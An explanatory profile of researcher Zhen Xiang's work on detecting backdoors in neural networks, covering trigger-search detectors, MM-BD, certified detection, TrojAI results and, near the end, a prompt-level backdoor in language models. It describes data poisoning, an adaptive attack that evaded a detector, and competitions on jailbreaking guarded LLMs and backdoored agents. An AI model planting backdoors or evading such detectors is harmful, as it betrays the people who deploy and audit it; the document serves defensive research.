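# Zhen Xiang: from backdoor detection at Penn State to AI agent safety at the University of Georgia

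## Zhen Xiang's career and the problem he began with

Zhen Xiang is an assistant professor in the School of Computing at the University of Georgia. He works on the security of machine learning. Most of his early papers deal with backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. He has since turned to large language models (LLMs) and to LLM agents, which use a language model to plan and to act through software tools.

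The work matters because people rely on models without seeing how they were trained. A company may hire a contractor to train a network, and millions of people may run an app without access to the data behind it. The US intelligence community funded TrojAI, a research programme on hidden triggers. Near the programme's end, AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, reported hopes that it would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models. Newer models have the same problem. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), a competition of the machine-learning security conference SaTML 2026, entrants try to repair backdoored language models without a clear account of how they were trained.

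### Education, posts and collaborators

Xiang's homepage lists a bachelor's degree in electronics and computer engineering from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2014), a master's in electrical engineering from the University of Pennsylvania, and a doctorate in electrical engineering from Pennsylvania State University (2022). David J. Miller and George Kesidis supervised his doctorate. His page at the University of Georgia's AI institute also lists the doctorate as electrical engineering, but a departmental profile at the university lists it as computer science. From 2022 to 2024 he was a postdoctoral researcher in Bo Li's Secure Learning Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He moved to the University of Georgia in the fall of 2024.

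Miller's field is signal processing. The publication list on Penn State's *David Miller* page covers sky surveys, gene interactions and network traffic, and much of the work builds a statistical description of ordinary data, then looks for data that fits it poorly. Kesidis, a professor of both computer science and electrical engineering, co-wrote much of the network security work, including papers on computer worms in 2006 and botnets in 2017. By 2017 the two had also begun to write about attacks on classifiers themselves. Xiang came to the subject a little later. His first paper with Miller on the list, from 2018, is about source coding, the compression of data, and his first on backdoors is from 2019. The list has a dozen of their joint papers, the latest from 2024, so they kept working together after Xiang left Penn State.

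Miller and Kesidis also have a company, Anomalee Inc., in State College, Pennsylvania. Anomalee is the applicant on their patent application, *Post-Training Detection and Identification of Backdoor-Poisoning Attacks* (Miller and Kesidis, 2021), which describes a way of finding backdoors in trained networks and goes back to a provisional filing in May 2019. About three months after that filing, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) presented a closely related method and reported that it did better than competing methods. The paper discloses the Anomalee affiliation in a footnote. Xiang is not an inventor on the patent application, but both his supervisors had a commercial interest in the approach, so tests by outsiders deserve extra weight.

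Miller, Xiang and Kesidis also wrote a textbook, *Adversarial Learning and Secure AI* (2023). It covers attacks on learning systems and defences against them in 350 pages, with student projects that get harder as the book goes on. The publisher, Cambridge University Press, describes it as the first textbook on adversarial learning.

Bo Li brought a different emphasis. According to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research on trustworthy AI, she is an associate professor who works on both the theory and the practice of trustworthy machine learning, and her honours include a Sloan fellowship and the IJCAI Computers and Thought Award. Her lab's long-term goal, according to her University of Illinois page, is to make systems that are robust, private and generalizable "with guarantees". Xiang's work in those years included such a guarantee, a proof that a backdoor cannot escape a detector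 under a certain condition.

### Professional service and stated aims

Xiang's departmental profile at the University of Georgia lists him as an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems for Video Technology* and a programme committee member for several machine-learning and security conferences.

Xiang's most visible service has been in competitions. *CLAS 2024* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, which they ran at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Xiang is listed first among the fifteen organisers and Bo Li last. In one track, entrants tried to draw harmful outputs from language models with built-in guardrails. In another, they received a code-writing model containing hundreds of backdoors and had to work out the trigger for each. In the third, they had to find backdoor triggers in agents, where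 the hidden behaviour is a malicious action instead of a piece of text. Two of the three tracks therefore applied a problem he had worked on at Penn State to a new kind of system. The organisers called CLAS the first competition to address the safety of both language models and agents.

A year earlier Xiang co-authored the paper for the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 with fifteen others, according to the organisers' starter kit, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes one track in which entrants had to discover the triggers for thousands of trojans in a language model, and another in which they had to provoke behaviour that a model's training was supposed to have removed. Authorship suggests that Xiang helped to organise the event, though the NeurIPS page names no organisers.

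People in Xiang's circle helped run the 2022 Trojan Removal Competition. Bo Li sat on its steering committee, and its chair, Yi Zeng, later organised CLAS with Xiang. The IEEE Computer Society's announcement (2023) does not mention Xiang. Competitors had to remove backdoors from infected networks, and 44 teams made 1,706 valid submissions. The winners reduced the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, to 0.12 per cent, with 98.14 per cent accuracy on poisoned inputs. Only six teams beat the best published methods. Many classic techniques damaged the model while cleaning it, and many worked only on certain datasets or network designs.

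On his homepage, which he wrote before moving to Georgia, Xiang gives his long-term goal as "theory-based defense approaches and security standards for safety-sensitive applications". The Illinois guarantees contribute to the theory-based defenses. There has been less work so far on the standards. A competition usefully gives everybody the same models and scoring, but it falls well short of a standard that a buyer or regulator could apply. The more recent page from the University of Georgia's AI institute is mostly about agents in healthcare, education and other high-stakes settings, and about "guardrail agents" that check what other agents do.

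Apart from these short statements, Xiang's views appear mainly in his papers and research pages. Nearly all of the papers have several authors, so it is often impossible to tell which opinions are his. In an early paper, a survey of attacks and defences called *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) urge researchers to state what the attacker and the defender each know, so that no hidden assumption helps a defence succeed in its own experiments. They also concede that attackers who know how a defence works have often beaten it.

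### What a backdoor attack is

The patent application by Miller and Kesidis gives the example of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that reads street signs. It learns from a large collection of labelled photographs, some of which come from people nobody has vetted. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs that have a small coloured sticker on them and labels the pictures "speed limit". The classifier learns from these that a stop sign with a sticker counts as a speed limit sign. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, because it learned what they look like from the correctly labelled pictures, but it will very probably misread one with the sticker.

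In this example, the sticker is the trigger, which the Penn State papers call a "backdoor pattern". Stop signs are the source class, the true category of the altered input, and speed limit signs are the target class, the wrong category that the attacker wants the classifier to give. Planting doctored examples in the training data is called data poisoning. An attack can have several source classes, and the trigger can be a change to the pixels so faint that a person looking through the training pictures would miss it. Xiang and colleagues point out that people can discover a visible trigger by accident. If a pair of glasses is the trigger for a face recognition system, for example, somebody may put on glasses for ordinary reasons and notice that the system's answer has changed.

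Engineers normally check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on new examples, but this is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor because none of the test photographs shows the sticker. The attack success rate is the share of stickered stop signs that the classifier calls speed limit signs. A classifier that labels 99 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly could have an attack success rate near zero or near 100 per cent. To find out which, the engineer would have to test signs with the sticker, and only the attacker knows that it is the trigger.

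The attacker also has good reason to preserve the classifier's ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues observe that a drop could make the classifier too poor to deploy and could also reveal the tampering. Most earlier data poisoning, by contrast, aimed to lower accuracy until the classifier was useless. A defender who starts with data known to be clean can detect such poisoning if accuracy falls after a new batch is added, though this is harder when none of the data is certain to be clean. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all, so this check can miss it.

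People also confuse backdoors with adversarial examples. An adversarial attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an individual input, often imperceptibly, until the classifier's output changes. Even networks trained without tampering are vulnerable to this. To find the right alteration, the attacker generally needs the classifier itself or a good imitation of it, which can be built through repeated queries. A backdoor attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, only a way to get a modest number of examples into the training set, so Xiang and colleagues regard backdoors as a serious practical threat. However, access to the training set is easy to get only when developers gather data from many unvetted sources or outsource training.

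In a network trained on clean data, a single alteration that flips the answer for every image in a class has to be much larger than one that flips it for a single image. A backdoor with a faint trigger is an exception, because the same small change works on nearly the whole source class, and the Penn State detectors look for this exception. Detectors for adversarial examples have no obvious use against backdoors, since they examine suspicious inputs and a defender who receives a new model may have none.

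### Three points at which to defend

Xiang and colleagues separate three situations according to what the defender has in hand.

Before or during training, the defender has the data and can search it for planted examples. A common approach in 2019 was to train a network on the suspect data and then examine its next-to-last layer, where the network has reduced each image to a list of features. In the street-sign example, genuine speed limit signs should have similar features. The network relies on different features to give stickered stop signs the same label, so they tend to form a separate cluster. The defender removes that cluster and retrains the network. Whoever builds the model can do this, but a customer who receives only the finished product cannot.

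Once the classifier is in use, a defender can also inspect each input as it arrives. A detector that does this might recognise the trigger, raise an alarm and even help to identify the person using it. In 2019 Xiang and colleagues knew of no such defence against backdoors, but the publication list on Miller's Penn State page includes one by 2022. The drawback is that the detector can raise the alarm only after somebody has tried the attack.

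Xiang's early work is mostly about the remaining situation, after training and before use. The defender has the trained network and a set of clean, labelled examples, but has never seen the training data. App users are in this position, as is an organisation with an old system whose training data no longer exist. The clean examples can come from a separate source, such as a second database of dog pictures for a dog-breed classifier, and there can be far too few of them to train a replacement. The defender first wants to know whether the network has a backdoor. If it does, the simplest remedy is to replace the network with one from a more trustworthy source. A defender who has also estimated the trigger can try to repair the network by adding the estimated trigger to clean images, giving them their correct labels, and training the network a little further so that it unlearns the association.

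In its call for proposals, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, allowed detectors to learn from sample networks labeled to show which had backdoors. Xiang and colleagues considered such a collection unrealistic in practice and did without it. This made the task even harder, because their detector had only the network being tested and a set of clean pictures to work with.

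## Finding a backdoor without the training data: the Penn State work

A defender who has the training data can search it for the planted examples. In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) compared two existing defences of this kind for deep neural networks (DNNs) with a new one of their own. In every test, the new defence caught at least 96 per cent of the planted images and wrongly removed at most 0.5 per cent of the clean ones. A defender who is given only the finished network can examine only its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can spot a backdoor by reading through those.

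In their other 2019 paper, Xiang and colleagues looked for the backdoor indirectly, using what researchers now call a reverse-engineering defence. The defender searches for the smallest input change that would act as a trigger and checks whether it is suspiciously small.

### Searching for the trigger

Suppose the defender wants to know whether someone has trained a street-sign classifier to label stop signs as speed limit signs. The defender takes clean pictures of stop signs and looks for a single change that, when applied to every picture, makes the classifier label most of them as speed limit signs. The search starts with no change. At each step, gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, adjusts the pixels in the direction that most raises the classifier's average probability for "speed limit". The search stops once the classifier labels a set share of the changed pictures as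 speed limit signs, 80 per cent in the main experiments, and the defender records the size of the change.

A small change suggests a backdoor, since a clean network would need a large one. The defender does not know which classes the attacker chose, so the search has to cover every ordered pair. A classifier with K classes needs K(K−1) searches, or 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

The search does not have to recover the attacker's exact trigger. In one test, Xiang and colleagues made the trigger six times stronger than it had to be, about as large as the changes needed to flip unattacked pairs. The search still found a faint copy of the pattern, roughly a twelfth of the size, and the detector caught all 25 networks. Detection depends on the weakest version of the trigger that the network responds to, so strengthening a faint pattern does not help an attacker avoid it. Visible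 triggers, such as a pair of glasses, can be far larger than the changes that flip an unattacked pair, so the Penn State group wrote a separate detector for them.

### From 90 sizes to one decision

The defender has no clean network to compare with, so the method judges whether a change is suspiciously small by comparing it with the changes for the network's other class pairs. It takes the reciprocal of each size, r = 1/size, which turns an unusually small change into an unusually large number. It then fits a null distribution, a curve that describes how these numbers would vary if there were no backdoor. Xiang and colleagues used a Gamma distribution, which covers positive values and has a long right tail.

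Any backdoored pairs among the 90 would distort this curve. The method assumes the attack has only one target class, so at most K−1 pairs can be backdoored, one for each possible source class. It sets aside the K−1 largest reciprocals and fits the curve to the remaining (K−1)^2. With ten classes, it sets aside 9 and uses 81.

Because the nine largest values may have nothing to do with a backdoor, the method treats the other 81 as the part of a distribution that lies below the smallest of the nine, and extends the curve beyond that point. If it treated the 81 as the whole set, the curve would fall away too early and ordinary large values would look strange. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 values instead, the detector found only about half of the attacked networks.

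The last step tests the largest reciprocal, r_max:

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

Here G(r_max) is the probability, according to the fitted curve, that a single reciprocal is no larger than r_max. If the 90 reciprocals are independent, the probability that all of them are no larger than r_max is G(r_max)^90. So p is the chance that a clean network would produce at least one reciprocal this large, and the detector raises an alarm if p is below 0.05.

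Suppose G(r_max) is 0.999. A one-in-a-thousand event with 90 chances to happen has probability p = 1 − 0.999^90, or about 0.086, which is too high to raise an alarm. If G(r_max) is 0.9999, p is about 0.009 and the alarm goes off. The pair that produced r_max gives the suspected source and target classes, and the change found for that pair is an estimate of the trigger.

A clean network can appear to have a backdoor when two of its classes resemble each other. If it already mistakes some cars for trucks, a fairly small change may make it misclassify the rest. Xiang and colleagues offer a correction based on how often the network already confuses the two classes. They concede that the correction does not help when two classes are very similar but the network rarely confuses them, so such a pair may still look like a backdoor.

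### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 clean classifiers and 25 backdoored ones for each of three attacks, and gave the defender 1,000 clean images. For comparison, they ran Neural Cleanse, a reverse-engineering detector that another group published in 2019.

| | Attack on a few pixels, one source class | Attack on the whole image, one source class | Attack on the whole image, nine source classes | Clean networks cleared |
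|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State detector, basic version | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, default version | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |

The Penn State detector also had the harder task, because it had to identify a correct source class as well as the target. In its two failures on the whole-image attack with one source class, it detected the attack and identified the right target but the wrong source. The trigger had also affected classes that resembled the source, which Xiang and colleagues call "collateral damage".

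Neural Cleanse assumes that an attack uses every class except the target as a source. For each possible target, it looks for one change that makes the network classify images from all the other classes as that target. With ten classes, this works well when the attacker used all nine others as sources. But if the attacker trained the network to misclassify only cars, the trigger may have little effect on a picture of a frog, and a change that also works on frogs, ships and horses has to be large. The true target class then looks much like any other. Neural Cleanse also produces only one number per class, and ten numbers are little evidence for deciding that one of them is abnormal. Lowering its detection threshold would not have solved the problem, because the scores of clean and attacked networks overlapped.

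The perfect record on clean networks should be read with some caution because there were only 25 of them. A detector that wrongly flags one clean network in twenty would still have about a 28 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in a sample that small.

### When there are only two classes

Many useful classifiers have just two classes, such as those that detect whether a patient has a disease or whether a review is positive or negative. With K = 2 there are two ordered pairs, and setting one aside leaves a single number, so the method cannot fit a distribution. Several attacks with different target classes also cause trouble, because the method assumes only one.

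Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, got round this by judging each class separately. They find the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer for one clean image, then try the same change on other images of the same class. In a clean network it usually fails, because the smallest change that works differs from image to image. In a backdoored network that change is often the trigger or something close to it, so it works on the other images too.

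The expected transferability, or ET, is the probability that a change found for one randomly chosen image also flips a second. Because there can be several nearly smallest changes, the detector repeats each search from different random starting points and counts a transfer if any of the changes works. For two random images from a class, define two probabilities:

- P_MT, the mutual-transfer probability, is the chance that each image's change flips the other image.
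- P_NT, the non-transfer probability, is the chance that neither does.

The paper proves that

ET = 1/2 + (P_MT − P_NT)/2

A transfer from the first image to the second is as likely as one in the other direction, so the two probabilities add up to 2 × ET. That sum counts mutual transfers twice and one-way transfers once. One-way transfers have probability 1 − P_MT − P_NT, so 2 × ET = 2 × P_MT + 1 − P_MT − P_NT. Dividing by two gives the formula, ET = ½ × (1 + P_MT − P_NT).

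In a clean network, neither change might transfer for 70 per cent of image pairs, both for 10 per cent, and only one for the remaining 20 per cent. ET would then be 0.5 + (0.1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.2. In an attacked network, both might transfer for 85 per cent of pairs and neither for 5 per cent, giving an ET of 0.5 + (0.85 − 0.05)/2 = 0.9. The detector raises an alarm when ET exceeds 1/2, which happens when pairs where both changes transfer outnumber pairs where neither does. Trigger size, by contrast, depends on image size, so a threshold that suits one dataset can be wrong for another.

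The formula holds for any classifier, but the threshold also relies on the observation that P_NT tends to be more than one half in clean networks. Xiang and colleagues checked this on 50 pairs of images for each of six clean networks, and it held for most but not all pairs. The fixed threshold is therefore well motivated but doesn't provide a guarantee. Xiang later pursued one at Illinois.

For the main experiment, they made 145 two-class problems from six image collections and gave the defender 20 clean images per class. One version of the detector, which searches for faint changes added to the image, found 136 of 145 attacked networks, identified every target class in them, and cleared all 145 clean networks. The other version, which searches for a small patch covering part of the image, found 103 of 105 attacked networks but cleared only 131 of the 145 clean ones. A defender usually won't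 know which type of trigger to expect, so Xiang and colleagues suggest running both versions in parallel. In this experiment, that would have falsely flagged 14 of the 145 clean networks, or nearly 10 per cent.

### MM-BD: looking at the network's confidence

Having to guess the type of trigger was a weakness of the whole approach. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to guess. Hang Wang and Xiang contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The textbook *Adversarial Learning and Secure AI* came out in 2023.

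A classifier gives every class a raw score and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. For each class, MM-BD looks for the input, out of all possible inputs, with the largest margin. It starts from images of random noise (30 in the experiments) and changes their pixels to increase the margin. The resulting image may not look like anything recognizable. The detector then sets aside the highest of the classes' maximum margins, fits a null distribution to the rest, and tests whether the highest is abnormal, much as in the 2019 method.

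A backdoor raises the margin because the trigger is much the same in every planted picture, while real birds vary a great deal. The network overfits to the trigger, which then pushes the target's score unusually high and the other scores down. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model, in which each score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose training has given every example a margin of at least τ in favour of its label. When the attacker adds a trigger to a stop sign and labels it "speed limit", the trigger has to cancel a margin of τ for "stop" and build one of τ for "speed limit", so it must contribute at least 2τ on its own. Deep networks are not linear, so this is an intuition and not a proof.

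The search starts from noise, so it needs no clean images. It also requires no assumptions about the trigger, because it measures the network's scores without trying to reconstruct what the attacker added.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested ten kinds of attack, with 30 networks for each. MM-BD found between 77 and 100 per cent of the attacks, depending on the kind. The 2019 Penn State method found at least 93 per cent of the attacks that added a faint change, which it was designed to detect, but only 13 to 63 per cent of those that used patches or blended patterns. MM-BD was also faster, taking 27 seconds per network, compared with nearly six minutes for the 2019 method.

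The 2019 method had raised no false alarms on 25 clean networks, but in these tests it wrongly flagged 7 of 30. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 13 of the 30, but it found at least 90 per cent of the patch attacks that had a single source class, so the number of source classes cannot be the only reason it did poorly in 2019. The faintness of the triggers probably mattered too.

MM-BD also produced false alarms. Its threshold should have flagged 5 per cent of clean networks, but the paper reports 13.3 per cent in one table and 11.3 per cent in another. With ten classes, there are only nine margins for fitting the null distribution. A stricter threshold removed the false alarms but reduced detection from 91 to 82 per cent. With two classes there would be just one margin, so MM-BD does not replace expected transferability. Clean networks trained on very unequal numbers of examples from each class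 can also trigger false alarms. On point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that laser scanners produce, MM-BD detected 7 of 10 attacked networks and cleared 8 of 10 clean ones, perhaps because clean networks of this type often have natural weaknesses that resemble backdoors.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a repair that limits how strongly each neuron can respond, using the lowest limits that keep the network accurate on a few clean images. With 20 images per class, it cut the attack success rate from over 90 per cent to about 12 per cent or less for most attacks. It did almost nothing against attacks whose trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image. The method was the runner-up in the first Trojan Removal Competition.

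### An attacker who knows the detector

In the hardest test in the *MM-BD* paper, the attacker has full control of training and full knowledge of the detector, and can train the network to keep the backdoor while making the margins look ordinary. The first version of this attack escaped detection at its strongest setting, but the network lost some accuracy and the attack succeeded less often. A second version did better, producing a network with an attack success rate of 96 per cent and an accuracy of almost 89 per cent. MM-BD gave that network a p-value of 0.34, far too high to flag it as backdoored.

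Wang and colleagues emphasise the time required. One pass through the training data took 62 minutes for the first version and 642 for the second, whereas ordinary training took 35 minutes in all. But 642 minutes is less than 11 hours on a small network, and a determined attacker could surely wait that long. The better protection is that many attackers can only slip examples into the data and cannot control training. This does not protect a customer who distrusts the company that trained the network.

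Both 2022 papers include an ethics statement with the same argument, that publication helps defenders because the backdoor attacks are well known and the code is already public. This is a good reason to publish experiments with standard attacks. It applies less well to the adaptive attack, which Wang and colleagues devised themselves, but leaving that attack out would have led users to overestimate the detector.

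### Where detection stands now

All of these scores are historical results from small networks, and the detectors' own designers ran the tests. Anomalee, the supervisors' company, is the first affiliation listed on the *MM-BD* paper, and a National Science Foundation small-business grant supported the work.

IARPA's TrojAI programme has since tried reverse-engineering detection on a much wider range of models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls the method trigger inversion and describes it as arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. The research teams, from Purdue, Indiana University, SRI International and elsewhere, built their own detectors, so the results are evidence about the general approach but not about the Penn State versions of it.

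The programme scored detectors by how reliably they ranked backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The best trigger-inversion scores on image classifiers ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 across rounds. In a 2024 round on large language models, two teams scored 1.00.

The perfect score came from a round in which every backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators ran the four top detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Only 12 backdoored models were available for this test, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made little difference. Weak backdoors still matter, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times does not need it to work every time. In one experiment, MM-BD also missed nine of ten networks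 whose backdoor worked 11 per cent of the time.

Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and that it can take a lot of computation. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours to scan one object-detection model in a round that allowed ten minutes, although a Purdue team found a way to scan one in a few hundred seconds. Clean models also develop "natural" trojans when they learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. These cause false alarms, and an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted ones.

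The report calls language models a security crisis and says that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection obsolete. The two perfect scores came from a round that used fixed sentences as triggers, while the warning is about triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Removing a backdoor without harming the model and confirming that it is gone are also unsolved problems. The programme did not evaluate advanced reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

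## Guaranteed detection, and backdoors in language models: the Illinois years

Xiang's Penn State detectors did well in tests, but good test results are weak evidence that a detector will catch attacks nobody has tried yet. In Bo Li's lab at Illinois, he worked on certified detection, which adds a proof that the detector will catch any attack meeting a stated condition. In *CBD*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper, Xiang, Xiong and Li presented what they describe as the first certified backdoor detector.

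The paper also proves a limit on how often the detector flags clean networks. The detection guarantee is useful only with such a limit, because a detector that flagged every network would also catch every attack.

### How CBD tests a network

The defender starts with the trained network and a few thousand clean, labelled images. From each of the K classes, the defender picks one image that the network classifies correctly and makes 1,024 copies of it. Each copy gets different random noise added to its pixels, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each image, the defender records the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to each class, then averages each class's share over the K images. The largest average is the local dominant probability, or LDP.

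Suppose there are four classes and the noise is so mild that every copy keeps the class of its original. Each class then averages 0.25, and the LDP is 0.25. Now suppose an attacker plants a backdoor targeting class 4, and 40 per cent of the noisy copies from each of the other classes end up in class 4. The average for class 4 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, so the LDP rises to 0.55.

A backdoor has this effect because a useful trigger must still work when the image is blurred or otherwise disturbed. The network therefore assigns a neighbourhood of images around each triggered image to the target class. If the trigger is faint, the clean image lies close to that neighbourhood, and adding noise moves some copies of the clean image into it.

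The defender still needs to know what LDP is normal. To find out, the defender trains "shadow" models, networks of the same design as the suspect one, on the small set of clean images. With so little data they are poorly trained, but they give a range of LDPs for networks without a backdoor. CBD then uses conformal prediction, a method that turns the suspect network's rank among the shadow models into a p-value:

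p = 1 − (1 + min(c, N − m)) / (N − m + 1)

Here N is the number of shadow models and c is the number with a lower LDP than the suspect network. Poorly trained networks sometimes have very high LDPs, so the defender can treat the m shadow models with the highest LDPs as outliers. CBD raises an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen level α, usually 0.05. With 100 shadow models and no outliers, the suspect network must have a higher LDP than 95 of them to trigger the alarm. With 20 outliers the threshold drops to 76, which catches more attacks but weakens the protection against false alarms.

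### The guarantee

Xiang and colleagues prove that CBD will detect an attack if

Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

- Δ is the size of the trigger: the largest change it makes to any of the K images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- s is the shadow-model score that the suspect network has to beat, such as the 95th lowest of 100.
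- π is the trigger's robustness. Add the trigger to each of the K images, add noise, and count the share of copies that the network still assigns to the target class. The lowest of the K shares is π.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below −1.28 one time in ten.

If σ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the bound for a robust trigger with π = 0.9 is 0.5 × (0.25 + 1.28), or about 0.77, and CBD is guaranteed to detect any such trigger smaller than that. With π = 0.7, the bound falls to 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.52), or about 0.39. When π is only 0.4, the same as s, the bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee detection of any such trigger.

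The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the triggered image and one around the clean image. Their centres are at most Δ apart, so if Δ is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap heavily. A large share of the clean image's copies must then also land in the target class. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the smallest possible share as 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − π) + Δ/σ), where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. For π = 0.9 and a trigger of size 0.75, this is about 41 per cent. The same bound holds for each of the K images, so the LDP is at least 0.41, above the threshold of 0.4.

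The argument holds however the attacker planted the backdoor, so it also covers the kind of attacker who beat MM-BD by controlling the training. To beat CBD, an attacker has to make the trigger larger, which people may notice, or more fragile, which makes it less useful.

The defender doesn't know Δ or π for a trigger that may not exist, so in practice the theorem is most useful when CBD finds no backdoor in a network. The defender can then rule out every trigger that meets the condition.

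The limit on false alarms assumes that properly trained clean networks tend to have lower LDPs than the shadow models, which was true of all four image collections in the paper. As the number of shadow models grows, the limit approaches α + (1 − α) × m/N, where m/N is the share of shadow models the defender treats as outliers. With α set at 5 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent when no models are treated as outliers and 24 per cent when a fifth are. Most of the best detection results came from treating a fifth as outliers.

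### How much the guarantee covers

For each image collection, Xiang and colleagues trained 50 clean networks and 50 backdoored ones. Every trigger was a random pattern of size 0.75 or less. A change of size 0.75, spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, would alter each value by about 0.014.

| Image collection | Attacks detected | Attacks covered by the guarantee | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
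|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (many kinds of object) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

Every attack that met the condition was detected, as the theorem requires. The table gives the best results over a range of noise levels and outlier settings, so a defender who had to choose the settings in advance might do worse.

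A separate test used three well-known trigger types and a rule that chose the noise level from the shadow models alone. With a fifth of the shadow models treated as outliers, CBD found 89 per cent of the attacks on average but wrongly flagged 5 of 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks. With none treated as outliers, it found 77 per cent and raised no false alarms. K-Arm, which has no guarantee, found 83 per cent with a threshold chosen to flag 5 per cent of clean networks. CBD's guarantee also covered far fewer attacks in this test. CBD caught 90 per cent of the attacks that put a small visible square on traffic signs, but only 15 per cent met the condition for the guarantee, because the square changes the image too much.

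Giving one class far more training images can cause false alarms with MM-BD, but it made no clear difference to the LDP in a test on 40 clean SVHN networks.

The theorem assumes one trigger and one target class. The same three researchers had worked on attacks with several target classes in *UMD*, a 2023 ICML conference paper. CBD also misses subtle triggers that differ from image to image. Xiang and colleagues reply that such triggers are fragile. When they added noise to each input many times and took a majority vote, the attacks soon stopped working, with little loss of accuracy.

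All the experiments used small images, which is common in the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that over 73 per cent had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only about 20 per cent on the much harder ImageNet-1K. When they tried a selection of defences on harder data, many did substantially worse than published results suggested. CBD's theorem would still hold for large images, but it could cover a much smaller share of real attacks.

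Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to training data in *RPP*. They add noise to each training image and flag the images for which the network's predictions barely change. They prove their own detection condition, and they too leave out attacks with several triggers or targets.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A proof from the year before CBD seems to rule out any such guarantee. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could keep a secret key for altering any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

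If the bank can only feed inputs to the classifier and look at the outputs, the company can hide such a backdoor in any model. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the tampered and original versions differ. If the bank can also inspect the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

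The two theorems are compatible because CBD's covers only triggers that are small and robust to noise. CBD tests a network's outputs on noisy images. If a hidden backdoor changed those outputs, CBD would have found an input on which the backdoored and clean networks differ, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved is infeasible for their backdoors. So the trigger must either fail when noise is present or be large compared with the noise, and in both cases CBD's theorem doesn't cover it.

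Goldwasser and colleagues also consider disabling a backdoor without detecting it, by adding noise to inputs. They show this can work if the defender knows how large the attacker's alterations can be. But an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design around it.

Xiang and colleagues hope to close the gap by combining certified detection with certified training. Certified detection catches strong backdoors, while certified training prevents a network from learning weak ones, such as those with few poisoned examples or a trigger that is hard to learn. They suggest that with both methods, every backdoor might one day be "either strong enough to be detected or weak enough to be disabled".

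This is a reasonable goal for an organisation that trains its own networks on data it doesn't fully trust. Certified training does not help the bank, because it works only if an honest party controls the training. The bank would need to verify that the company had trained the classifier properly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods for this, but these methods take a lot of resources and do not cover the case where the bank is also paying for the company's expertise.

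### A backdoor in the prompt

All of these results concern tampering with the network itself. Most people who use commercial language models cannot see the weights, and most attackers cannot change them. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker could still create a backdoor. Xiang wrote the paper with Xiong, Li and three researchers from universities in Washington state: Fengqing Jiang, Bhaskar Ramasubramanian and Radha Poovendran. It appeared at the ICLR conference.

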